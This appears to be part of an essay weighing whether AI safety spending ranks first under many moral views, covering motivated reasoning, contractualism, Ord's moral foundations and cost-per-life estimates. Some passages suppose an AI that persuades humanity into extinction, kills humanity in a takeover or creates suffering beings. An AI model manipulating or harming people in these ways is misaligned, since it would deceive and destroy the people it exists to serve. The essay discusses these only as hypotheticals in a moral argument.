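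Jervis called this pattern irrational consistency, in which people believe that the policy they prefer is better on several logically unrelated counts. He also described it as overkill, because supporters end up with more reasons than they need. Someone who thinks that fallout from nuclear tests kills thousands of people could support a ban while admitting that it would have some military disadvantage. If they also believe that the tests are useless, they don't have to admit any drawback.

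The claim that AI safety comes first on every moral view also depends on the answers to separate questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how cheaply people can prevent it and how much good the same money would do elsewhere. A preference for AI safety could influence all of these answers. But Jervis was describing people who had already taken sides, so it is hard to tell whether their preference shaped their beliefs or the reverse. Psychologists have since tested this with experiments.

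### From moral judgement to factual belief

In 2015, Nebraska's legislators overrode their governor to abolish the death penalty. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto point out in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that both sides claimed that morality and the facts supported their position. Supporters of abolition said that the death penalty was immoral and didn't deter crime, while the governor said that it was consistent with Catholic teaching and kept the public safe.

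Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, tested how common this is by surveying 1,567 visitors to a moral psychology website on four issues: the death penalty, forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research, and teaching teenagers about condoms. For each issue, participants rated how wrong the practice was, including whether it would be wrong even if it worked, and then estimated its costs and benefits.

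On all four issues, people who thought a practice was wrong even if it worked also tended to think it didn't work. The Pacific Standard article *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* gives condom education as an example. The more strongly participants believed condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were, and the more they expected the lessons to encourage sex. Someone who objects to a practice regardless of its results doesn't logically need to believe that the results are bad.

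The same pattern appeared in the footbridge dilemma, an imaginary case in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save several people. Participants who thought it was wrong to push him also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and he would suffer more pain. Liu and colleagues report similar results for vegetarianism, marijuana, global warming and same-sex marriage.

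A survey can't rule out that people infer wrongness from harm. Someone may oppose the death penalty because they think it executes innocent people and prevents no murders, then call it "inherently" wrong because the survey offers no better way to express strong opposition. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment that measured participants' moral and factual beliefs about the death penalty before and after each participant read one of two essays. One essay argued that the death penalty is right in itself, and the other that it is wrong in itself. Neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit.

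The essays changed participants' moral judgements and their factual beliefs. Those who read the essay against the death penalty came to think it more likely that innocent people would be executed and less likely that executions prevented crime. Those who read the essay in favour moved the other way. The essays contained no evidence about these questions, so participants reasoning directly from harm to wrongness can't explain the change.

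Readers whom the essay persuades that abolitionists are right about morality may reasonably trust them more about deterrence too, which might explain part of the change in factual beliefs. Participants also answered the same factual questions twice, and some may have adjusted their second answers to fit the moral position they had just taken. So the experiment is good evidence that moral persuasion can change factual beliefs, but weaker evidence that the people whose beliefs changed were reasoning badly.

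People's preferences can also influence which moral principle they apply. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred musicians. In one version, the man was Black and the musicians belonged to the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was white and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were significantly more willing to sacrifice the white man, and they appealed to the rule against killing mainly when it protected the Black man. Conservatives were more even-handed in this experiment, but in a related study they excused civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did.

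Someone who appeals to several moral views can reach the same recommendation by adjusting their factual assumptions or by changing which view they emphasise. For example, an advocate who cites future generations when the estimated risk is low, and living people when it is high, will always have an argument for AI safety.

### How liking a technology changes its apparent risks

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something's risks and benefits by how they feel about it overall. For example, people who like nuclear power tend to rate it as both safer and more useful than people who dislike it do. In reality, high risk more often goes with high benefit, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

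*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two studies that tested this idea. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and air travel. About half of them had roughly five seconds for each rating. Students who rated an item's benefits higher tended to rate its risks lower, and this tendency was stronger among the hurried students. The correlation, averaged across items, was −0.37 for them and −0.12 for the others. This fits the idea that people rely more on feelings when they have less time to think, although the sample was small.

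The second study bears more directly on how one preference can align several beliefs. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about each technology and rated its risks and benefits again. Each student's texts covered only risks or only benefits, and presented them as either high or low. If students relied on an overall feeling, a text about risks should also have changed their ratings of benefits.

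Information about a technology's risks often changed how students rated its benefits too. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) registered their design and analysis in advance, then repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each text affected the rating it did not discuss, on a scale from 1 to 10.

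| What participants read | Change the affect heuristic predicts | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks are high | Lower benefits | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Higher benefits | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Lower risks | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Higher risks | Risks fell by 0.14 |

The first three results support the prediction. The last does not, because texts about low benefits made people rate the benefits much lower but didn't make the technologies seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about benefits may provoke weaker feelings than news about risks, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

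The effect is reliable but modest. Efendic and colleagues report correlations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one between changes in the rating that a text discussed and changes in the other rating. These correlations are large, but each is based on only twelve group results, one for each combination of text and technology. They show that the groups' ratings usually moved in the predicted direction, but participants' ratings moved by about a point or less.

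Neither team showed that feelings caused the changes. Some participants may have interpreted "beneficial" as "good on balance", in which case they were right to raise their rating when they learned that a technology was safer. Others may have sensibly inferred, for example, that a safe power plant will have fewer costly shutdowns. The studies also didn't cover AI, so applying them to beliefs about AI requires assuming that people judge it much as they judge nuclear power or food preservatives.

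### When aligned beliefs are reasonable

Facts can also change preferences. In research at Arizona State University, Miske found that correcting people's factual errors lowered their support for the death penalty. Ringel and colleagues also accept that moral attitudes and factual beliefs influence each other. Someone's beliefs could line up in at least three ways without a preference having distorted any of them.

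Separate beliefs can align because they rely on a shared premise. For example, someone who learns that AI systems are very hard to control should raise their estimates of the risk to both living people and future generations.

AI's risks and benefits both depend on how powerful it becomes. An AI system able to overpower humanity would probably also be able to speed up medical research, so people who expect very powerful AI should usually expect both large dangers and large benefits. The affect heuristic predicts the opposite pattern, in which people who fear AI see little use in it and people who like it see little danger. If someone's beliefs fit this second pattern, the alignment is suspicious and one should ask for the reason. There may be a good one, since an AI system could be excellent at designing drugs and still have no means of seizing power.

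Beliefs can also line up because people choose their side after weighing the considerations. Suppose people judge three unrelated questions about a policy honestly, and each answer is equally likely to favour the policy or count against it. Each person supports the policy if at least two of their answers favour it. Four of the eight equally likely sets of answers lead to support. In one of those four, all three answers favour the policy, and in the other three, one answer counts against it.

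On any given question, 75% of the policy's supporters will therefore have an answer that favours it, compared with 25% of its opponents. The two sides differ on average on every question, even though nobody's preference has influenced their beliefs. If a poll found that supporters of AI regulation rate the risk higher and the cost of regulation lower than opponents do, that would not by itself be evidence of bias.

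Unlike irrational consistency, this model predicts that only a quarter of the policy's supporters think all three answers favour it, and that the other three quarters would admit their opponents are right about something. Jervis saw people's answers line up much more often, since opponents of a test ban usually disagreed with its supporters on all three questions. Honest sorting alone can't produce this pattern, though it could if a single fact had influenced several of the answers.

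Bias is harder to judge in campaigners than in ordinary supporters. If people campaign for a policy only when they think every consideration favours it, then all campaigners will say that every consideration favours it, even if they are all sincere and unbiased.

Finally, people can get aligned beliefs from their community. Ringel and colleagues describe how people choose friends and media that share their politics, which reinforces their beliefs. Someone who learns about AI risk, the value of safety research and the weaknesses of other causes from one community may end up with matching beliefs without having wanted any of them to be true. Trusting well-informed friends is often reasonable, but if the community is wrong about several questions for the same reason, its members will be too.

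### What the experiments imply about an advocate

A preference can change a conclusion by distorting several beliefs slightly. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 million saves 80 living people if spent on AI safety and 250 if spent on bednets. Suppose someone who favours AI safety doubles both the estimated risk, to 0.2%, and the share of it that $1 billion would remove, to 2%. Together, these changes raise the figure for AI safety to 320, which is higher than the figure for bednets. Neither change would look unreasonable by itself, so this kind of bias is hard to notice, even for the person who has it.

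Evidence about groups is still a poor guide to whether a particular advocate has made this mistake. In 331 cases in Finucane and colleagues' second study, a text changed the rating it discussed in the intended direction. The other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of those cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%. A guess that a given student's other rating had moved as predicted would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

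Professional advocates also differ from students who have just read a paragraph about food preservatives. They have thought about AI for longer, which might protect them, but they care more about the answer. Liu and Ditto found that moral and factual beliefs were more closely aligned among people with strong moral convictions and people who considered themselves well informed.

*Motivated consequentialist reasoning*, a commentary from the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that people who are good at careful analysis may be especially good at finding support for what they already believe. Arguments about consequences make this easier because they often rest on disputed evidence and guesses about how people will behave. This applies to estimates of AI risk, which depend on predictions about technology that doesn't exist yet.

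An advocate's confidence isn't much of a guide to whether they have the facts right. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction makes people more confident in their factual judgements but not more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a strongly moralised belief.

In Eleanor's calculation, the experiments are a reason to raise b, the chance that an advocate would claim agreement where there is none. How far to raise it for a particular person depends on evidence about that person, such as which of their beliefs came first or whether they ever admit that a consideration counts against their position.

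People who dismiss AI risk can have the same bias. Liu and Ditto found that moral and factual beliefs were more closely aligned among conservatives, but the difference was modest and the alignment was significant among liberals too. Someone who dislikes regulation may conclude that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, that safety research wouldn't prevent one and that new rules would mainly help China. These are separate questions, and a person could think the risk is small but easy to reduce, or that it is large but regulation would make it worse. A critic of AI safety who believes every consideration counts against it deserves the same suspicion as an advocate who believes every consideration supports it.

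## The claim that nearly every moral view should prioritise human survival

Some writers claim much wider agreement than just between the present-person view and the total view. Wiblin (2017), in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, calls the welfare of future generations our "number one moral concern", whether morality is based on common sense, consequences or rules. Such wide agreement would be very surprising statistically. If five unrelated moral views ranked ten options, the chance that all five put the same option first would be 1 in 10,000. Real moral views are correlated, so the true chance is higher, but agreement among many views still needs some common cause.

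### Extinction would end whatever one values

Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, proposes preventing human extinction as a cause that people with very different values could share. He imagines someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. This person might spend their days in galleries, earn money in finance to pay artists, or campaign for arts funding, but they also have a reason to care about extinction, because it would end all experience of art. The same reasoning works for almost anything else people value for its own sake. Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred such values from Caspar Oesterheld, including adventure, beauty, monogamy, punctuality and racism.

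Leech acknowledges that many viewpoints unsurprisingly regard the end of the world as bad. His argument that preventing it is the most important thing to do requires that extinction be fairly likely fairly soon, and that people can do something about it. He also assumes a consequentialist who gives reasonable weight to future lives, and argues that for such a person, a lifetime of promoting art directly is unlikely to outweigh all future art.

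A lot depends on that last assumption. Suppose $1 million spent on commissions adds a millionth of a year's worth of art to the world. The same sum spent on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures. If people would otherwise go on making art at today's rate for a million years, the safety spending preserves a hundredth of a year's worth in expectation, which is 10,000 times what the commissions add. If the art lover cares only about the next fifty years, the safety spending preserves at most half a millionth of a year's worth, which is less than the commissions add.

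Leech's argument turns each value on Oesterheld's list into the view that one should maximise the total amount of something over all of time. These views differ only in what should be maximised, so they aren't a hundred separate rankings that happen to agree.

A reader of the essay commented that the argument also works in reverse. Suffering is bad and extinction would end all of it, so there is a reason to favour extinction. Leech replied that few people have the absence of something as their main value. The reader thought that people agree even more about what is bad, such as cruelty and injustice, than about what is good. If so, whether survival is worth having depends on whether the good outweighs the bad, which Leech's argument doesn't settle.

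Leech lists the people who don't have to work on existential risk:

- people who are well over 99% sure that nothing can affect whether humanity goes extinct
- egoists
- "parochialists", who think their responsibility to those close to them outweighs any responsibility to distant strangers
- nihilists, who think there are no moral properties
- Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers, who think one should honour a value in one's own conduct, not promote it in the world
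- people who think that life is bad in itself, or that human life does more harm than good
- people who would rather work to prevent futures that contain enormous suffering
- people who don't think probabilities or expected value should guide moral decisions
- people who think that having enough of the good matters and having more does not

This is a long list of exceptions to an argument about very different worldviews. Parochialists may well be a majority of humanity, since most people put their families and neighbours far ahead of strangers. Leech says he doesn't know how many people honour values. A Christian reader suggested another exception, that believers may leave the size of the future population to God and so worry somewhat less about extinction.

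Leech nearly exempted people with person-affecting views too, but decided that they probably have to act if the chance of extinction within a lifetime is high enough. He suggested 1% as a possible threshold. He was 70% confident in the whole argument, and noted that convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade themselves or others.

He originally also exempted people who are very sure that extinction won't happen. He changed his mind because the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if extinction is very unlikely, humanity has a longer future to protect. In a simple model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1/r, so the gain is exactly one century, whether r is 10% or 0.001%.

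In this model, a longtermist should value removing a given share of the risk equally, whether the risk is high or low. The gain is also much smaller than the size of the future suggests, unless later centuries are safer than this one. On the present-person view, removing the same share of a lower risk does less good, so someone who holds this view and is confident that extinction won't happen still has a good reason to work on something else.

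### Very bad, worth reducing, or worth reducing first

People who argue for wide agreement often run together three claims:

1. Human extinction would be very bad.
2. Reducing the risk of extinction is worth something.
3. Reducing the risk of extinction is the best use of the next dollar.

The second claim requires some way to reduce the risk, and the third requires a comparison with everything else the dollar could buy. Most people would agree that losing their home in a fire would be terrible and that a second smoke alarm is worth something, but few would conclude that they should buy the alarm before anything else.

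*Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, similarly distinguishes between thinking that reducing existential risk is good and prioritising it. The entry suggests that progress on existential risk may be much harder than on, say, the welfare of farmed animals. Longtermists think that the greater importance of existential risk makes up for this, but someone who considers it about as important as other global problems may have no reason to put it first.

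The first claim has very broad support. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) identifies a "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Most philosophers who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed accept this too. David Benatar, for example, rejects any extinction that involves killing people and thinks humanity should end through people choosing not to have children.

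The consensus covers only the process of going extinct. Philosophers fall into three camps on the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths that bring it about. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what would never happen afterwards. On pro-extinctionist views, the absence of humanity would be an improvement.

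Torres describes a case where the camps would disagree. A superintelligent AI uses sound philosophical arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out peacefully over 120 years. People with equivalence views would presumably have no objection, while those with further-loss views would consider it a colossal tragedy. All three camps would agree that the killing in a violent AI takeover was terrible. Torres holds an equivalence view and still thinks there are very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe, but doubts that AI is likely to cause one.

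### Ord's five foundations

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives five reasons, which he calls moral foundations, to care about existential risk. The table lists them, and its last column, which is not Ord's, applies them to the earlier example of a refuge that lets a few thousand people survive and rebuild.

| Foundation | Why extinction would be bad | Would a refuge help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The future | It would destroy everything that later generations could have been and done | Yes, if the survivors rebuilt |
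| The present | It would kill everyone alive and probably cause many of them great suffering | Hardly |
| The past | It would break a partnership in which each generation adds to what earlier ones built | Yes, if the survivors kept enough of what they inherited |
| Civilisational virtues | Neglecting the risk would show that humanity lacked patience, prudence and wisdom | Partly, since building one shows foresight |
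| Cosmic significance | It might remove the only beings in the universe able to act for moral reasons | Yes |

The third foundation comes from Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. The fourth treats humanity as a single agent whose character we can judge, as we might call a person reckless.

These five reasons are not fully independent. The argument from the present is clearly separate from the rest, because it depends on the deaths of people now alive. The argument from the past is partly separate, because someone could think we owe it to our ancestors to continue their work without thinking it good to create happy people. But the arguments from the past and the future both matter here only if humanity would otherwise last long enough to do something worthwhile. The argument from cosmic significance also requires that no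 one else in the universe can reason about right and wrong, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Of the five foundations, civilisational virtue is the least independent. Ignoring a danger is imprudent only if the danger is serious enough to deserve attention, so an appeal to prudence assumes that the danger is serious and can't also be evidence that it is. All five rely on the same estimate of the risk, as do the present-person view and the total view.

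The foundations give good support to the first two claims about extinction. The third depends on how much each foundation weighs against, for example, the life of a child with malaria. It is hard to say how many such lives a duty to one's ancestors, prudence or cosmic significance is worth. Only the present and the future can be measured in lives, and only the future involves astronomical numbers of them. Ord thinks the loss of humanity's future is the greatest reason to confront the risk. In an interview with Fitch, he described extinction as destroying "not just our present, but humanity's entire future".

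The order in which Ord took up his causes counts against the suspicion that he found new arguments for a cause he already had. He worked on global poverty and founded Giving What We Can before he wrote about extinction.

### Contractualism and small claims

Under contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to each person it affects. Only individuals can object, and they can't combine their objections. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his.

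Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses contractualism to argue for malaria prevention. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.

First, contractualists should prevent a grave harm to a few people before tiny harms to a great many, as in the case of Jones.

Second, contractualists should treat risks in the same way. The strength of someone's claim to help depends on how much they can expect to benefit from it. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while helping Amy would save half a life. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, so a contractualist should probably help her.

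Third, bednets reduce some people's risk of death by far more than work on existential risk reduces anyone's. People who don't yet exist have especially weak claims, because any particular possible person is extremely unlikely to be born, even if we fix who the parents are. A large future population therefore contributes a vast number of negligible claims, which a contractualist can't add together.

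Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk would take priority if the chance of extinction within the lifetimes of people alive today were high enough and a donor could reduce that chance by enough. But it doubts that most people's views about AI would meet these conditions.

Suppose $1 million buys bednets for 400,000 people and saves 250 of them, so that each recipient's chance of dying falls by 1 in 1,600. Suppose also that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of this risk, lowering it from 10% to 9.9%. Then $1 million spent on AI safety reduces each living person's chance of dying by 1 in a million. Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, cutting the risk by the same proportion would reduce each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 100,000. A person in great danger can therefore have a weak claim on a donor if the donor can do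 little to reduce that danger.

The result changes with the size of the budget. At a 10% risk, $1 billion spent on AI safety reduces everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, which is more than a bednet does for its recipient. Spending more on bednets mostly protects more people rather than giving each person a stronger claim. A thousand donors with $1 million each should therefore all choose bednets, but a government deciding how to spend the same $1 billion should choose AI safety. It is odd for the right choice to depend on how many people control the money.

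The contractualist comparison between bednets and AI safety also depends on what the donor knows about the recipients. A donor usually doesn't know who will receive the bednets. If the 400,000 recipients come from a population of 200 million at equal risk, each person in that population gains only a 1 in 800,000 reduction in their chance of dying. This is close to the 1 in a million reduction that everyone alive gains from AI safety. Rethink Priorities allows that a contractualist can help the larger group when its members' claims are nearly as strong, and the eight billion people who gain from AI safety are forty times as many as the 200 million.

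So the contractualist argument is a much better objection to counting future generations than to protecting living people from a high risk. A contractualist might also care about fates worse than death, in which case someone who faces a tiny chance of decades of torture by a hostile AI could have a stronger claim than someone who faces a much larger chance of dying from malaria. Rethink Priorities accepts this in principle, but thinks the probabilities may be too low for it to matter.

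### Counting suffering but not happiness

Many people think it would be wrong to create a child who will live in agony, but not wrong to decide against having a child who would be happy. Asymmetric views generalise this intuition by counting future suffering against an outcome without counting future happiness in its favour. On the simplest versions, what happens after the present generation can only count against human survival.

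Extinction would still be bad for the people it killed, so the question is how much future suffering would outweigh their deaths. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate is 10^14 future lives. If one in 12,500 of those lives were so miserable that creating it was as bad as the death of someone alive today, there would be eight billion such lives, enough to cancel out the deaths of everyone now living. If such lives were any more common, humanity's survival would do more harm than good.

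On milder asymmetric views, future happiness can make up for future suffering but is never a reason to create people. Such views need not favour extinction, though they give little reason to care about a large future. Even defenders of stricter views don't usually describe extinction as good. Torres quotes Simon Knutsson, who thinks an empty world is the best possible world but would not call it good.

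Someone with an asymmetric view can still consider AI safety a top priority, because AI could cause immense suffering that continues after human extinction. For example, an AI that replaced humanity might create huge numbers of beings that suffer. But unlike a longtermist who wants a large and happy future, this person should want AI safety researchers to focus on preventing the worst AI outcomes rather than on making survival more likely, and might even oppose a refuge. The two would agree that AI safety comes first but disagree about whether humanity should survive.

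### Valuing humanity for its own sake

One can also defend human survival without counting the happiness of future people. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to continue. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. Fanciullo explains that Frick likens humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Valuing such things properly requires being disposed to make sure they survive.

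Frick defended the asymmetry between creating happy and miserable people in his doctoral thesis, so his support for human survival is good evidence that different moral views agree on it. His argument doesn't use a premise that longtermists usually rely on. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen also treats conserving what is valuable and increasing the number of flourishing lives as separate reasons for humanity to survive, and notes that some people doubt that extinction would be regrettable at all.

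Frick and the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who has examined extinction from a contractualist point of view, both assume that people who never exist aren't harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* objects to this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, possible people could have a complaint against extinction. But on Rethink Priorities' argument, each of them would have only a minuscule claim, which would not be enough to make preventing extinction a contractualist's top priority.

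Frick's argument supports giving some weight, perhaps a great deal, to reducing the risk of extinction. It less clearly supports making this the top priority. A country that treasures a cathedral should repair the roof, but it doesn't have to close hospitals to pay for it. Humanity's final value also doesn't obviously grow with its population, so a future of 10^24 people isn't necessarily ten billion times more worth conserving than one of 10^14.

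The two reasons also have different implications for what should survive. On the total view, a galaxy full of happy AIs might be a good outcome, but someone who wants to conserve humanity would have lost what they valued. Torres points out that Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. On that definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, if it counted as our descendant. Two people who agree that humanity must survive could therefore disagree about whether it had survived such a takeover.

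## Cost per life saved when only people alive today count

On the present-person view, the cost-effectiveness of AI safety depends on how many living people each dollar would save. Estimates of the cost of reducing extinction risk range from less than $100 to about $100,000 per life saved. They all count roughly the same deaths, those of people now alive, so the thousandfold spread comes almost entirely from disagreement about how large the risk is and how much each dollar can reduce it.

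### Lewis's estimate

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Lewis made a rough estimate for extinction from any cause, not just AI. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38, and world life expectancy was 70.5, so he assumed that each would lose 32.5 years in a sudden extinction, or 247 billion life-years in total. He put the risk at 1% over the century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 each year. He then imagined a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts each year's risk by one hundredth, or about 1 in a million.

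With these round numbers, a year of the project saves 247,000 life-years. Lewis gives about 330,000, probably because he entered ranges instead of single values and their averages were slightly higher. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, yet he reports a mean cost of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

The likely explanation is that the average of many ratios differs from the ratio of two averages. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 60,000 life-years or 600,000. On average it saves 330,000, at about $3,000 each. But the cost per life-year is $16,700 in the first case and $1,700 in the second, and those two costs average $9,200. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible should use the $3,000 figure. If she funded two such projects and one saved 60,000 life-years and the other 600,000, she would spend $2 billion to save 660,000,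 or about $3,000 each.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy on the present-person view, and better than extra spending on health care in rich countries. But he thought it unlikely to be the best buy, and added that "we should be suspicious if it were". It is still unlikely to be the best buy at the lower figure of $3,000 per life-year. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the cost of saving a life with bednets at $5,500. If a child who survives malaria lives for another 60 years, that is about $90 per life-year, less than a thirtieth of the $3,000 figure.

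Lewis did not think it outlandish to disagree. Someone who believes extinction is unusually likely, or unusually easy to prevent, could prioritize preventing it above all else even if only living people count. He thought such a person would mostly disagree with him about facts rather than population ethics.

The cost per life saved can depend heavily on whether spending is assumed to be a single payment or a yearly one. In the discussion beneath *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a reader got about $40 per life-year from the same inputs because he took the $1 billion to be a single payment that lowered the risk for the whole century. Lewis replied that he meant $1 billion every year. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety assumes a single payment with a century-long effect. At a 1% risk, this implies $1,250 per life, while Lewis's assumption implies about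 $100,000, although in both cases $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the project, since a research result remains useful after the money runs out but inspections need funding every year.

Another reader had worked on a model that put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2050 at 7%. It assumed that 10,000 researchers, each costing £50,000 a year, could lower this by one percentage point in ten years. This gave a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life, or £50 per person saved. The reader said the assumption about researchers was unreasonable and the true cost should be at least ten to a hundred times higher.

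Readers also disagreed about what the estimate should count. One argued that Lewis had been too pessimistic, because work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic also prevents pandemics that would kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. The reader thought that including these much more likely pandemics might raise the value tenfold.

Another reader questioned Lewis's measure of how bad a death is, which counts every year the victim would otherwise have lived. The reader said that most people with person-affecting views think death is worse for those with stronger psychological ties to their own future, so a 20-year-old's death is worse than a baby's. On that view, preventing extinction is less valuable because everyone's distant years count for less. Bednets are also less valuable because they mostly save young children, so it isn't obvious which option the change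 favors.

### Lifland's comparison

In 2022, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tested the claim that existential risk would be a priority even if future people didn't matter. He estimated the cost of saving one human life, or doing as much good, in several causes.

| Cause | Cost per life or equivalent | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | $100 million to $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
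| AI | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as the best global health charities |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | About a hundredth of the cost that a published estimate implies |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% chance of a war that kills five billion people |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

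The AI figure builds on an estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It had suggested that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed the spending would continue for 30 years and total $3 billion. He used Ord's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and treated the 1% as a share of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves eight million of the eight billion people alive, at $375 each.

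Taken at face value, Lifland's estimates make AI safety twelve times better than global health and slightly better than animal welfare. He nevertheless concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people. He thought his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, so he treated all the causes as roughly equal. He was, if anything, more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours about how much the money would achieve. He suspected that some people who work on AI risk overestimate what their work can do, partly because this helps them stay motivated. It felt to him like suspicious convergence that the same cause would come first whether one cares about future people as much as present people or not at all.

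Some of Lifland's other figures are even weaker. The published estimate for pandemics implied a cost of $104,000 per life. He reduced this to $1,000 because the estimate was meant to be conservative and because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. The figure for existential risk in general came from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay. As a reader pointed out, being willing to pay a price doesn't show that anyone can deliver at that price. Some of the projects behind the proposal, such as refuges, also wouldn't stop most living people from dying.

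The present-person view counts only people, so the figure for animal welfare doesn't belong in a comparison based on it. Extending the view to animals alive today would barely help the case for animal welfare. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so almost none of those alive when a donor gives money would live long enough to benefit from a reform. Removing animal welfare, AI safety's closest competitor in the table, leaves global health as the main alternative.

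### The break-even point

At $4,500 per life, $1 billion spent on global health saves about 222,000 people, or 0.0028% of the eight billion alive. To match this, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0028 percentage points, or 1 in 36,000. GiveWell's current cost estimates for its top charities run from $3,500 per life for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bednets, which puts the break-even point between 0.0023 and 0.0036 percentage points. Counting life-years instead of lives would nearly double it, because a typical child saved from malaria has more years left than the average person.

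How demanding this standard is depends on the size of the risk. $1 billion has to remove only 1/3,600 of the risk if it is 10%, but 1/36 if it is 0.1%.

These fractions are easier to judge against current spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because they count some money twice, and more than half of the 2026 total is a $1 billion budget that also covers other catastrophic risks. A decade of spending at $1.85 billion a year would break even if it removed about 0.5% of a 10% risk, 5% of a 1% risk, or half of a 0.1% risk. It seems easy to believe that the spending could remove 0.5% of a 10% risk, but not that it could remove half of a 0.1% risk.

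The Oxford Prioritisation Project had earlier done a similar calculation for existential risk in general. According to a reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, the project found that £10,000 would have to reduce the risk by 4 parts in 10 billion to match bednets. Lewis's model implies that the money would reduce the risk by only about a fortieth of that.

### What current forecasts imply

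Lifland's 10% came from a book published in 2020. Forecasts available in 2026 still disagree widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project whose automated forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

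Older estimates vary just as much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study involving 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts. The study put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey that asked researchers about the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave more than 25%.

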